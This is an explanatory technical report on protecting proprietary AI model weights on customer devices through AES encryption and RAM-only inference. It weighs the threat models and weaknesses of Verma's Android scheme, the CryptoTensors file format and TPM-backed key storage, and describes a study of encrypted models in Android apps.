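# Encrypting model weights and running inference only in RAM to protect proprietary models on local devices

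## How weight encryption with RAM-only inference works, and whom it is meant to stop

Weight encryption is a way to protect a proprietary AI model on hardware its maker does not control, such as a customer's phone, laptop or office server. The maker encrypts the model file before shipping it. When someone uses the model, software on the device decrypts the file into working memory (RAM) only, so the device's storage never holds a readable copy. Inference means running a trained model on new input, and RAM-only inference does this from the decrypted copy in memory. Samsung's Knox security platform and Apple's Core ML, the framework that runs models in iPhone apps, both follow this pattern, according to *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences for models on phones and other small devices.

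### Weights and why companies guard them

A trained model consists of an architecture, which specifies the calculation, and weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the calculation gives useful answers. Many architectures are public. The money spent on training pays for the weights, and anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can modify the model or run it on any suitable machine.

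They are also small enough to copy easily. A model with 8 billion weights at one byte each takes up 8 GB. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a design for running language models inside a phone's protected memory, uses a model of this size, Llama-3-8B in its one-byte form, as an example. Llama's weights are public, so it only stands in for a proprietary model of the same size. Ordinary smartphones have at most 24 GB of RAM, so such a model fits, but only tightly. Most models inside apps are far smaller. The real ones that Nayan and colleagues used for timing tests ranged from 1 MB to 1,340 MB.

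A company could avoid this problem by keeping the model on its own servers, but rules in healthcare and finance limit sending sensitive data to outside servers, and a remote model adds delay and uses bandwidth (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*). If someone copies the model from a device, its maker could lose the money spent developing it, which Wang and colleagues put at possibly millions of dollars, and the resulting lead over competitors.

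Theft can also do harm when nobody resells the model. Nayan and colleagues note that an attacker with the weights can find inputs that fool the model, test whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or look for ways past a face-authentication check. Defence researchers seem to care more about theft than attack researchers do. In the 71 works that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about a quarter of the attack papers dealt with stealing the model, compared with half of the defence papers.

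### AES, modes of operation and the authentication tag

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is the usual cipher for encrypting the weights. It is symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the design after a public competition and specified it in *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001). AES works on blocks of 128 bits, or 16 bytes, and the key determines which output block each input block produces. It repeats a round of four operations (one round uses only three): substituting bytes, shifting rows, mixing columns and combining the result with material derived from the key. AES uses 10 rounds with a 128-bit key, 12 with a 192-bit key and 14 with the 256-bit key of AES-256.

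The cipher defines only how to encrypt a single block, and an 8 GB model file contains 500 million blocks. The mode of operation defines how to apply the cipher to the whole file, and NIST's standard requires an approved mode.

The simplest mode, ECB, encrypts each block separately. Identical blocks produce identical output, so a stretch of zeros in the weights would show up as a repeating pattern in the encrypted file. Counter mode, CTR, avoids this by encrypting a running counter instead of the data, which yields a stream of random-looking bytes, and combining that stream with the file bit by bit. Decryption repeats the same operation. Software can start decrypting in the middle of the file, which is convenient for loading a model one layer at a time.

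CTR encryption hides the weights but does not detect tampering. If someone flips a bit in the encrypted file, the same bit flips in the decrypted weights. Suppose that bit counts for 4 in a whole-number weight. Flipping it adds 4 if the bit was 0 and subtracts 4 if it was 1, so the direction in which the model's answers shift reveals the original bit. An attacker who could repeat this across the file might recover the weights without the key. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) gives this danger as the reason for using authenticated encryption.

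Authenticated encryption also detects changes to the encrypted data. The common form is Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which Dworkin (2007) specified in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*. GCM encrypts in counter mode and then computes an authentication tag, a value of up to 16 bytes that depends on the key and the whole encrypted message. The device recomputes the tag before it uses the weights and rejects the file if the result differs from the original tag. Without the key, nobody can realistically produce a valid tag for an altered file.

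GCM's security depends strongly on the length of the tag and on a starting value that never repeats for different messages, according to NIST (2023). The revision that NIST is now preparing drops tags shorter than 96 bits. If a company released two versions of a model under the same key and starting value, someone with both files could combine them to cancel out the random-looking stream, leaving the difference between the two sets of weights.

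### Why attackers leave the cipher alone

A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need roughly 10^51 years to try them all.

Methods cleverer than trying every key barely help. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) presented the first attack on the full cipher that was faster than trying every key. It cut the work for AES-128 from 2^128 steps to 2^126.1, and for AES-256 from 2^256 to about 2^254.4. That is three to four times less work, but still infeasible.

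Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that an Anthropic model found in July 2026 on AES-128 reduced to 7 of its 10 rounds. It runs 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks. The attacker must get the key's holder to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing and then carry out about 2^89 cipher operations, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). An outsider with an 8 GB encrypted model file has only about 2^29 blocks, and chose none of them because the model maker encrypted the file on its own premises. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, thought the model's failure to find an attack on the full cipher was perhaps the more telling result.

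Rumours in late November 2026 that an AI company could break modern cryptography do not change this either. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the rumours concerned lattice-based encryption, a different family of methods, and the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe.

So a person who wants the weights looks for the key, or lets the device do the decrypting and takes the result.

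### From the factory to memory

Products differ in detail, but the scheme generally runs in this order:

1. **Encrypt.** The maker generates a random key and encrypts the weight file on its own machines, storing the starting value and the tag alongside.
2. **Ship.** The encrypted file goes out inside the app package or as a separate download.
3. **Obtain the key.** The app may contain the key, or a server may send it after checking a licence or an account. The device may also store the key in encrypted form under a second key that the hardware guards, as in the design by Wang and colleagues.
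4. **Decrypt into memory.** The software reads the file, checks the tag and places the readable weights in RAM.
5. **Run.** The processor, or a graphics or AI chip beside it, computes answers from those weights.
6. **Erase.** The software overwrites the weights and the key before it hands the memory back to the operating system.

During the first three steps the weights are at rest, stored on disk or flash. From the fourth step on they are in use, held in memory while the processor works on them. AES protects the weights at rest, and the RAM-only rule keeps a readable copy from getting back into storage, where it would survive a restart. A developer loses this second protection by decrypting to a temporary file for convenience, or by forgetting that operating systems may move rarely used memory to disk or write it into a crash report.

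Decrypting the weights takes little time or energy. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds. Wang and colleagues, using a different library on an Arm development board, measured 0.9 seconds for 8 GB. Nayan and colleagues' AES test used 3.28 joules, compared with around 30 for the other attacks and defences they measured.

Many developers still don't encrypt their models. Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android app packages dating from 2020 onwards and found about 3,000 distinct models in them, of which 33.8% were accessible to anyone who unpacked the app. They suspect that developers skip encryption because most of the available tools either tie them to one vendor or are built for TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework that accounted for only about 7% of the models found.

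### Why the weights must be readable in use

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying weights by inputs and adding the products. With weights 3 and −2 and inputs 5 and 4, the result is 3 × 5 + (−2) × 4 = 7. If the processor used the encrypted bytes instead, it would get a number unrelated to 7, because a good cipher removes every arithmetic pattern linking the encrypted data to the original. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but Nayan and colleagues judge it far too slow for real applications. Schemes such as *Amulet* (2025) disguise the weights with methods that need less computation, then compute on the disguised version.

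The practical choice is to decrypt the weights once and leave them in RAM for as long as the model is running. Software could instead keep them encrypted in RAM and decrypt each portion just before use, but a standard language model uses all its weights for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. At the speed that Wang and colleagues measured, decrypting 8 GB for every token would add 0.9 seconds to each, and the portion in use would still be readable.

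On an ordinary device, 8 GB of readable weights sit in RAM, where the operating system normally protects them by preventing one program from reading another's memory.

### The customer as adversary

Encryption usually lets two parties who trust each other keep out a third, as when a bank and its customer share a key that an eavesdropper on the network doesn't have. With a shipped model, the maker wants to keep out the device owner, meaning the person or firm that controls the hardware. But the owner's machine must be able to decrypt the weights for the product to work, so the owner also receives the key.

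A licence check before the key is sent does not solve this, since a paying customer passes it. Hiding the key inside the app has a poor record. Nayan and colleagues cite earlier work that found keys in the same download as the models they were supposed to protect. The owner may not even need the key. Root access gives full control of the operating system, including the power to read other programs' memory, and phone owners regularly obtain it by "jailbreaking" their devices. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how someone with root access can capture a model as it loads, even if no readable copy is ever written to storage. Most of the software that runs models is open source, which helps the attacker find out where the readable weights will appear.

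The scheme still makes models harder to steal in bulk. A script can unpack the apps in an entire app store, but capturing a model from memory requires getting a particular app to run its model on a particular device. When Nayan and colleagues tried a published memory-extraction tool on ten randomly chosen encrypted models, they recovered none of them in full. Some apps resisted the tool, and others required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account before they would start the model. Little of this difficulty came from the encryption, though, and it would not much hinder someone who wants one specific model and has the right bank account.

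### Four kinds of attack, six attackers

Nayan and colleagues sort attacks into four categories, which they illustrate with an Android health app that diagnoses skin cancer, diabetes and memory loss. Alice tries each attack in turn to steal the app's model, and Bob defends it. In an app-based attack, Alice downloads the app and unpacks it, but Bob has encrypted the model file. In a device-based attack, she runs the app and tries to copy the model out of memory, but Bob has moved the model into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor and its memory that the main operating system cannot read. In a communication-based attack, she watches the traffic between the protected and unprotected parts of the phone, and Bob shuffles that traffic at random. In a model-based attack, she sends the model chosen questions and trains a copy on the answers, and Bob starts giving misleading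 answers to suspicious questions.

Encrypting the file is Bob's opening move only. Nayan and colleagues conclude that app-based, device-based and communication-based defences are each insufficient alone.

Their categories describe where the model leaks. For judging a product it also helps to know who is attacking and what that person can reach, because a thief and a customer may go after the same file with very different chances. Six attackers cover the cases in the following sections:

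| Attacker | What the attacker can reach | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| File copier | The encrypted file, for example from an app store or a backup | App-based |
| Thief with a switched-off device | Everything in storage, including any key kept there; the RAM is empty | App-based |
| Another app without privileges | A running device, with only the rights that any app has | Communication-based |
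| Owner with root access | All storage, and all memory that the main operating system can read | Device-based |
| Laboratory attacker | The chips, the wiring between them, their power draw and radio emissions | Communication-based |
| Querier | The model's inputs and outputs | Model-based |

File encryption works best against someone who only copies the files, as long as the key is not in the same package. Someone who steals the device is harder to stop, because an app that works offline must keep its key somewhere on the device. The thief can decrypt the weights if the key is in ordinary storage, but gets only 8 GB of unreadable data if the hardware protects it. The operating system mostly blocks other apps without privileges, though such an app might pick up hints from shared parts of the chip, such as timing differences in the processor's cache. An app that finds a flaw giving it root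 access is much more dangerous, because it can then do what the owner can do.

Designers of protection schemes tend to defend against one or two of these attackers and exclude the others. *CryptoTensors* (2025), an encrypted file format, defends against someone who has the complete file but no keys, and it assumes the service that delivers the keys is trustworthy. Wang and colleagues defend against the owner with root access but exclude physical attacks on the memory chips, because TrustZone, the TEE technology in most phones, does not encrypt memory. *LoREnc* (2026), which encrypts parts of a model's weights, assumes device owners can readily inspect memory but excludes leaked keys and physical side channels (clues such as power draw).

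Encrypting the weights does not stop an attacker from training a copy on the model's answers, because this attack, called distillation, needs no access to the weights. The quality of the copy depends on the questions and on how complicated the original is. Nayan and colleagues doubt that distillation is practical on small devices, since even 10,000 questions would visibly raise power consumption, and the defender might notice and cut the attacker off. Their objection applies to an attacker using someone else's device. An owner who queries a model offline pays for the electricity, and the maker won't notice unless the app counts the questions.

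## Two implementations: an Android app scheme and an encrypted file format for language models

A developer who wants to encrypt a model can write the code from scratch or adopt an encrypted file format. *Encryption and Real Time Decryption for protecting Machine Learning models* (Verma, 2021) provides code for Android apps, with timings for models of up to 24 MB. *CryptoTensors* presents an encrypted file format for language models, with tests on models of up to 65 GB. Both designs keep the decrypted weights in RAM, but they handle keys very differently, and Verma's code has two flaws that a developer who reuses it could easily copy.

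### An encrypted model inside an Android app

Verma, then a student at the National Institute of Technology in Hamirpur, India, found problems with the usual ways of keeping people from copying a model out of an app package. Renaming the model file offers very little protection. Running the model on a server costs money and slows the app down. Some developers leave the last layer's weights out of the package and attach them when the app runs, which takes extra work and computing time. Others have the app download the model after installation, but a phone owner with root access can copy the readable file from the app's folder.

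Verma's alternative is to encrypt the model before release. The developer reads the model file into memory, encrypts it with AES and a text key of 16 characters, and puts the result into the app package as a generic data file. The key goes on a server. When the app needs the model, it does the following:

1. It reads the encrypted file into a byte array, a plain block of memory.
2. It requests the key from the server and presents a signed token to show that it may have it.
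3. It converts the key from text to bytes and sets up Java's AES cipher for decryption.
4. It decrypts the whole file in one go into a second byte array.
5. It copies the result into a buffer, from which TensorFlow Lite, the phone version of the TensorFlow framework, loads the model.

The app does this on a background thread so that the screen does not freeze, and no readable copy of the model reaches storage.

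The app needs a connection to fetch the key whenever it loads the model, so the scheme loses one of the benefits of running a model locally. Verma would have preferred to keep the key on the phone, but knew that people can find keys in an app's settings or compiled code, and left the problem to future work. The token is also a weak check, because every installed copy of the app has to be able to get the key, including an attacker's. Every user has the same encrypted file and therefore the same key. Anyone who captures the key can pass it on, and it will decrypt every copy until the developer encrypts the model again and ships an update.

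Verma timed the decryption of six image models on two phones:

| Model | Size (MB) | 8 cores, 2,000 MHz (ms) | 4 cores, 578 MHz (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Squared Net | 2.5 | 203 | 266 |
| SSD MobileNet | 4.2 | 279 | 349 |
| Inception V2 | 11.3 | 643 | 772 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 16.0 | 894 | 1,159 |
| MnasNet 1.0 | 17.5 | 933 | 1,151 |
| Inception V3 | 23.9 | 1,766 | 2,071 |

A wait of one or two seconds on a background thread is acceptable for models of this size. The second phone took only 17% to 31% longer, although its processor's clock speed was less than a third of the first phone's. Perhaps the processor ran faster under load than its listed speed. The number of cores should make little difference, because the code decrypts on a single thread.

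### A key of 128 bits instead of 256

Verma intended to use AES-256, which needs a 32-byte key. He reasoned that 16 characters would make 32 bytes because Java stores each character in two bytes.

However, the code converts the key to bytes with getBytes() instead of using the characters as Java stores them. When the programmer names no character encoding, getBytes() uses the platform's default, which on Android is always UTF-8, according to Google's Android Developers documentation. UTF-8 stores an unaccented letter, a digit or a common punctuation mark in one byte, so a key of 16 such characters has 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Java raises no error, because 16 bytes is also a valid AES key length, and the app runs AES-128 instead of AES-256.

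This mistake alone would not give an attacker access, since a random 128-bit key is also too long to guess. But a text key has fewer possible values than its length suggests. If it consists of letters and digits, each of its 16 characters has 62 options, which gives 62^16 or about 5 × 10^28 keys, equivalent to about 95 bits. A machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need roughly 1,500 years to test them all. That is enough protection if a computer picked the characters at random, but if a person made up something memorable, an attacker has far fewer candidates to try. Android Developers shows how to have the system generate a random 256-bit key, which avoids both problems.

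### ECB mode and a pruned model

The code also requests the cipher as plain "AES", without naming a mode of operation. Two of Java's standard cryptography components then use ECB, which encrypts each 16-byte block separately, according to Oracle's *JDK Providers Documentation*. Oracle advises against ECB for more than one block of data, since it can lead to "trivial and full disclosure of confidential data". Defaults can differ between Java implementations, so Oracle's documentation doesn't show what happens on a phone. For Android, Google's *Remediation for Unsafe Encryption Mode Usage* lists plain "AES" as one of the settings that trigger its alert to developers whose apps use ECB. Google's example of the faulty code is nearly identical to Verma's.

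The printed code uses a variable that it never defines, so the program that Verma timed must have differed at least slightly, and it could have specified an encryption mode. But the paper doesn't mention a mode, an initialization vector or an authentication tag, and a developer who follows it will end up with ECB.

Many developers made such mistakes around that time. In a 2013 study cited in the coding guidelines of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, 88% of the Google Play apps that used cryptographic functions broke at least one of six basic rules, which included avoiding ECB and constant keys. Error Prone, a tool that checks Java code for common errors, now flags the plain "AES" setting.

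How much ECB gives away depends on the model. Developers often shrink a model by pruning, which means setting the least useful weights to zero. Suppose each weight takes one byte, so that a block holds 16 weights, and compare three blocks of a pruned model under ECB and under counter mode, which GCM uses for its encryption. The output bytes here are made up:

| Block | Weights | ECB output starts with | Counter mode output starts with |
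|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 zeros | 8C 41 F7 | 3E 90 12 |
| 2 | 16 other values | 5B D0 26 | A7 1C 6F |
| 3 | 16 zeros | 8C 41 F7 | D2 58 E4 |

Blocks 1 and 3 match under ECB but not under counter mode.

A 23.9 MB file has about 1.5 million blocks. If 90% of its weights are zero, in random positions, the chance that a given block contains only zeros is 0.9^16, or about 18.5%, so about 277,000 blocks of the encrypted file would be identical. Anyone could find them without the key by counting repeated blocks, and correctly guess that the most common block stands for zeros. If 50% of the weights are zero, the chance falls to 1 in 65,536, and only about 23 blocks would match. But if the developer pruned whole rows of a weight matrix, the zeros form long runs that are detectable even when the overall share of zeros is modest.

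An attacker could use this map to work out roughly where the layers begin and end and how heavily the developer pruned each one, but could not run the model, because the map does not contain the other weights. Updates also leak information if the developer encrypts the new version under the same key. Every unchanged block of weights at the same alignment then produces the same output as before, so a competitor can see which layers the developer retrained.

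The US National Vulnerability Database treats using ECB for confidential data as a severe flaw, according to NIST's *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A*. NIST's draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) proposes to retire ECB as a way of keeping data confidential.

ECB also doesn't detect tampering. Flipping a bit in the encrypted file scrambles its whole 16-byte block on decryption, which is less useful to an attacker than the precise changes possible in counter mode. But an attacker can move, repeat or delete whole blocks, or insert blocks from an older version encrypted with the same key, and the app will still load the altered model.

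Google recommends replacing plain "AES" with GCM, which hides repeated blocks and adds an authentication tag. This usually makes each file 28 bytes larger, 12 for the starting value and 16 for the tag. Google's Android Developers site also lists CBC as acceptable. CBC hides repeated blocks by mixing each block with the encrypted block before it. GCM is the better choice for a model file because, as NIST points out, an attacker can make predictable changes to data decrypted with CBC unless the developer adds a separate authentication code.

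### Ten minutes for a language model

At the speed Verma measured for the largest model, about 13.5 MB per second, decrypting 8 GB would take almost ten minutes. Wang and colleagues decrypted the same amount in 0.9 seconds on their development board, about 650 times as fast.

The gap comes from the hardware or the software rather than from AES itself. Most current processors have special instructions for AES, and a good library can use them on several cores at once. Verma's phones may have lacked these instructions, or the library may not have used them. The unnecessary delay hardly matters for a small model, where it is part of a one-off wait of two seconds, but with a language model the choice of library decides whether the product is usable.

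Memory use also grows with the model. When the code copies the decrypted model into the buffer for TensorFlow Lite, the phone holds three copies of similar size: the encrypted array, the decrypted array and the buffer. Together they take up about 72 MB for the 23.9 MB model. An 8 GB model would need 24 GB, the total memory of the best-equipped ordinary phones, but the code would fail sooner because a single Java array cannot hold more than about 2 GB.

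Verma suggested splitting large models into fragments and decrypting them on parallel threads, which would shorten the wait. Splitting would also save memory if the app erased each fragment before reading the next. With 100 MB fragments handled one at a time, the app would need about 200 MB on top of the finished model instead of 16 GB. Each fragment would need its own tag, because software should not use any weights before checking the tag that covers them.

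### What "only in RAM" requires

The first requirement is that the software running the model can load it from memory. TensorFlow Lite can, so Verma's code never needs a temporary file. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, can also load models in its own format from memory. For models in ONNX, a common exchange format, it cannot read weights from memory if they are stored in a separate file from the model description. A developer with such a model would have to convert it first or write the decrypted weights to a temporary file.

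OpenVINO leaves encryption, decryption and authentication to third-party tools such as OpenSSL. In its sample code, the user types a password, and the program decrypts the model into a temporary block of memory and loads it from there. The sample code in *Encrypt a model*, a guide for the Unity game engine, instead decrypts the file as a stream while the engine loads it, so the program does not need to hold the entire encrypted file in memory. It writes the starting value to the beginning of the file but adds no authentication tag, so it shares Verma's weakness against tampering. Unity warns that some types of stream may not support models over 2 GB. The developer supplies the key, and the guide does not explain where to keep it.

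When memory runs short, the operating system can move decrypted weights from RAM to swap, a reserved area of the disk. The Linux manual page that Debian publishes warns that an attacker might still find secrets there long after the program has erased them from RAM and closed. Encryption makes a model's weights more likely to end up in swap. Software usually maps an unencrypted model file directly into memory, so the operating system can drop part of it and read it from the file again later. Decrypted weights have no readable file to reload from, so the operating system has to write them to swap to free their memory.

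A program can ask the operating system to lock its memory, which keeps it out of swap. For a language model, this makes 8 GB of RAM unavailable to other programs, and operating systems often limit how much memory an ordinary program may lock. Locking doesn't protect against hibernation. According to Debian, the suspend mode on laptops and some desktop computers saves a copy of RAM to disk regardless of memory locks. To address this, the app could unload the model before the computer goes to sleep, or the developer could require customers to encrypt the whole disk. Full-disk encryption helps if someone steals the laptop while it is off, but it doesn't protect the model from the owner, who has the password.

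Crash dumps could also copy the complete weights out of RAM. The developer should turn them off and check that no error-reporting service sends memory contents to an outside company. Some frameworks save a converted copy of a model to storage to speed up the next start, so the developer needs to turn that off or encrypt the copy.

Finally, the program has to erase the weights and the key after use, which Verma's code does not do. The decrypted array stays in memory until Java's automatic clean-up reuses the space, at a time the developer does not control. The key arrives as a Java string, which a program cannot overwrite, so receiving it as bytes would be better. If the model runs on a graphics chip, the program also has to clear that chip's memory.

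These precautions remove unintended copies, such as those a thief might find on a stolen laptop, but they do little to stop an owner with root access.

### CryptoTensors: a separate key for each tensor

Software that runs language models on PCs and servers usually loads the weights in pieces and sends them to a graphics chip or another accelerator. A design that decrypts the whole file at once, like Verma's, is poorly suited to this process. *CryptoTensors*, which Huifeng Zhu of Huawei and three colleagues released in December 2025, encrypts each piece separately so that existing software can load models as before.

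The format extends Safetensors, a widely used file format from the model-hosting company Hugging Face. A Safetensors file begins with a readable header that lists the name, shape, number type and file position of every tensor, which is a table of numbers such as a weight matrix. The numbers themselves follow the header. Software can therefore load one tensor without reading the rest, but it could not do this if the maker encrypted the header too.

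CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and encrypts tensors in the body. The header gains four entries:

- **Keys**: identifiers for the encryption and signing keys, and where to get them, for example from a local file, a web address or a key server.
- **Encryption data**: for each encrypted tensor, the starting value, the authentication tag and an encrypted copy of the tensor's key.
- **Policies**: conditions under which the software may load the model and the key server may release the key.
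- **Signature**: a digital signature over the header, which exposes any change to the other entries.

The header stores the starting values and tags, so each encrypted tensor takes up as many bytes as the original and the positions listed in the header stay correct. Ordinary Safetensors software can open an encrypted file, but the numbers it loads will be meaningless. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights in 399 tensors, encryption added 99 KB to a file of about 16 GB.

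The maker's software generates a random key for each tensor, encrypts the tensor with it, and then encrypts all the tensor keys with a single master key. In the tests, both steps used AES-256 in GCM mode. Because each tensor has its own key, two tensors or two releases of a model cannot accidentally share the same combination of key and starting value. Each tensor also has its own tag, so the loading software can detect tampering in one tensor without reading the whole file. To change the master key, the maker only has to re-encrypt the 399 tensor keys and sign the new header, leaving the 16 GB body unchanged.

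The readable header reveals the names and shapes of the tensors, which describe the architecture fairly completely. Many companies that would use the format fine-tune a public model, meaning they train it further on their own data, so their architecture is already public. But a company with an unusual architecture would reveal it to everyone who downloads the file.

Makers can also encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a random 10% of the tensors in Qwen3-8B added only about 5% to the time it took to save the model, while encrypting all of them added 56%. According to *CryptoTensors*, a maker could get strong confidentiality with little overhead by encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts. That claim about confidentiality is untested, because the tests measured only time and memory and did not include attempts to reconstruct the encrypted tensors or train replacements for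 them. It is most plausible when the unencrypted part is identical to a public model and contains no secrets.

### Access policies and the key server

When the loading software finds the extra entries in a header, it fetches the signing key and verifies the signature. It then evaluates the local policy, for which it may collect information about the computer, such as a device identifier. If the policy allows loading, the software sends the header and this information to the key server. The server verifies the signature again, applies the remote policy and returns the master key. The software then decrypts each tensor when a program first requests it and keeps the decrypted copy in memory.

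The maker writes the policies in Rego, a language for access rules. A policy might release the key only to computers on a customer's list, or only until a licence expires. These policies are much more flexible than Verma's server, which gives every copy of the app the same key.

The local policy runs on the customer's computer in software that the customer can change, so a determined customer can bypass it. The remote policy runs on the maker's server, where the customer cannot change it, but it relies on what the customer's computer reports about itself. A modified program could report a false device identifier unless the information comes from hardware attestation.

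The signature has a similar gap. The loading software finds the signing key through a reference in the same header that the signature protects. Someone who rewrites the policies could also replace that reference and sign the result with their own key. To prevent this, the key server needs its own list of trusted signers, and that server's security is outside the scope of *CryptoTensors*.

### The cost of loading

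The tests in *CryptoTensors* covered six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, in two programs: Transformers, Hugging Face's general library for running models, and vLLM, which serves language models to many users at once. The results for three of the models show the pattern:

| Model and program | Loading, unencrypted (s) | Loading, encrypted (s) | Tokens per second, unencrypted | Tokens per second, encrypted |
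|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Transformers | 1.2 | 2.7 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Transformers | 4.6 | 25.6 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, Transformers | 21.2 | 107.7 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, vLLM | 0.3 | 2.1 | 197.2 | 193.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, vLLM | 1.7 | 27.1 | 115.9 | 112.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, vLLM | 7.6 | 111.9 | 43.1 | 42.9 |

Encryption makes the model take much longer to load, about 16 times as long for Qwen3-8B in vLLM. It barely affects the model's speed after that, because the program then works with decrypted weights.

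Little of that delay comes from AES. Loading one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds, including 0.055 seconds for decryption, 0.185 seconds for copying the encrypted data, and 0.168 seconds for converting the result into a Python object (both programs are written in Python). At that speed, AES would need only about 3 seconds to decrypt all of Qwen3-8B. The loading times in the table come from a prototype and should improve, because the designers plan to remove the unnecessary copies.

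The comparison probably also overstates how much encryption would slow loading for a customer. The test machine stored the models on an ordinary hard disk, which typically reads about 200 MB per second, so reading 16 GB should take more than a minute. The unencrypted Qwen3-8B loaded in less than five seconds, so its file must already have been in RAM, where operating systems keep recently read data. The first time a model is loaded after such a machine is switched on, reading the disk would take most of the time, and encryption would add relatively little.

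Memory could be the bigger problem on a customer's PC. Loading the 300 MiB tensor took almost 900 MiB at the peak because the software held the encrypted data, the decrypted data and the Python object at once, much like the three copies in Verma's code. In a test that read all of Qwen3-8B into main memory with PyTorch, the machine-learning framework both programs are built on, encryption raised the peak from about 15 GiB to 46 GiB. A PC with 32 GB of RAM could load the unencrypted file but not the encrypted one. The increase was smaller, about 3.4 GiB, in Transformers, which moved the weights on to the accelerator.

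### An authorised user has the weights

*CryptoTensors* assumes an attacker who has the file but no keys, and its design is sound against that attacker. A model's maker can publish the encrypted file on a public website, and people who download it cannot use it without the master key.

The encrypted file format cannot stop a paying customer who decides to copy the model. Once the customer's computer has the master key, the loading software decrypts the tensors into the memory of an ordinary Python program, which the customer can change to save them. This doesn't require root access on a shared machine or any special skill in reading memory. The format therefore makes sense for customers whom the maker trusts, or whom a contract binds, but who might lose a file or pass it on carelessly.

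The software has since moved beyond the prototype. A Python library based on the paper CryptoTensors (2026) had a release in March 2026. CryptoTensors also offers a version that replaces the Safetensors package, so programs can load encrypted models without code changes. vLLM could already load encrypted weights through CoreWeave's Tensorizer, but Tensorizer uses its own file format. KoalaVault's *Koava* converts Safetensors files to the encrypted format and uploads them to KoalaVault's platform and to Hugging Face.

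According to CryptoTensors, the library's documentation lists environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program), files and the program's own code as sources for keys. These are convenient for testing. In a product, storing the master key in a file next to the model would undo most of the protection, since anyone who copies the folder gets both.

### In the app, on a server or in a security chip

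The encryption in both designs is only as good as the place where the key lives. Three places are common, and they differ in which of the attackers from the previous section they stop:

| Key location | Someone who copies the files | Thief with a switched-off device | Owner with root access | Works offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the app package | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Yes |
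| On a server, sent at each start | Stopped | Stopped, if the thief cannot log in | Not stopped | No |
| In a TPM security chip | Stopped | Storage is useless in another machine | Not stopped | Yes |

A developer who keeps the key in the app package can split the key up or hide it in compiled code, but the app has to reconstruct it, and anyone patient enough can follow the same steps.

A server gives the maker more control because it can refuse keys to customers whose licences have expired, give each customer a different key and record unusual requests. To use different keys, the server has to encrypt the model separately for each customer, or encrypt it once and wrap the model's key for each customer, which takes far less work. Refusing a key doesn't stop a customer who has already saved the key or the weights.

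A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or an equivalent program in protected firmware, that can hold a key and use it for other software without ever releasing it. Many PCs have one. For phones, Android Developers recommends the Android Keystore system when an app needs stronger key protection. In *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption*, Bang and Lee tested model encryption with a firmware TPM in 2025 on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. They encrypted two important layers of ResNet-18, an image model, with AES-256 in GCM mode and left the rest readable. If someone copies the files to another device, that device cannot load the two encrypted layers because it has no access to the key.

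The maker can also tie the key to the software the device started with. The TPM records this software during start-up and will not use the key if the record has changed. A thief who starts a stolen device from a different operating system to get root access would then be unable to decrypt the model. But if the thief starts the device normally and the app opens without a password, the model works as it does for the owner.

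The first load in Bang and Lee's prototype took 127 milliseconds, compared with 100 without encryption, and later runs took no longer than unencrypted ones. Their breakdown does not quite match this 27-millisecond increase, since they give 31.6 milliseconds for setting up the TPM and about 5 more for decrypting and preparing a layer. Perhaps the setup happens before the load they timed. Either way, the delay is too short for a user to notice. For a model of several gigabytes, the maker could encrypt the weights with an ordinary random key and have the TPM protect only that 32-byte key, so the weights would not need to pass through the TPM.

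Readable weights stay in RAM longer than Bang and Lee describe. They wipe the temporary buffer after each layer, but the program that runs the model keeps its own copy of the layer, which it needs for every new input. They acknowledge that an attacker with root access can read the weights in memory. As a possible next step, they suggest white-box cryptography, which disguises secret values inside the program's calculations, though they note that it has known weaknesses. They did not test whether an attacker could bypass the TPM by training replacements for the two encrypted layers from the readable ones.

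## A test of protected models in 46,753 Android apps

Bang and Lee accepted that an attacker with root access could read the weights in memory, but they did not try this on commercial software. Sun, Sun and Lu had already done so in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020). They searched 46,753 Android apps for models, measured how many developers encrypted them, and tried to recover a sample of the encrypted models from the memory of their own phones. The final version, with Alan Mislove as a fourth author, appeared at USENIX Security in August 2021. The figures describe apps from about 2020, most of them from Chinese stores.

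### Searching the apps

The researchers downloaded trending and new apps from all 55 categories of Google Play, and recently updated apps from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their program, ModelXRay, unpacked each app and searched its compiled code for the names of machine-learning frameworks. It then looked for files whose name or folder suggested they might be models, ignoring anything under 8 KB.

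File names alone are not a reliable way to identify models. When the researchers examined 100 apps by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention, and many model files had generic extensions such as ".bin" or ".dat".

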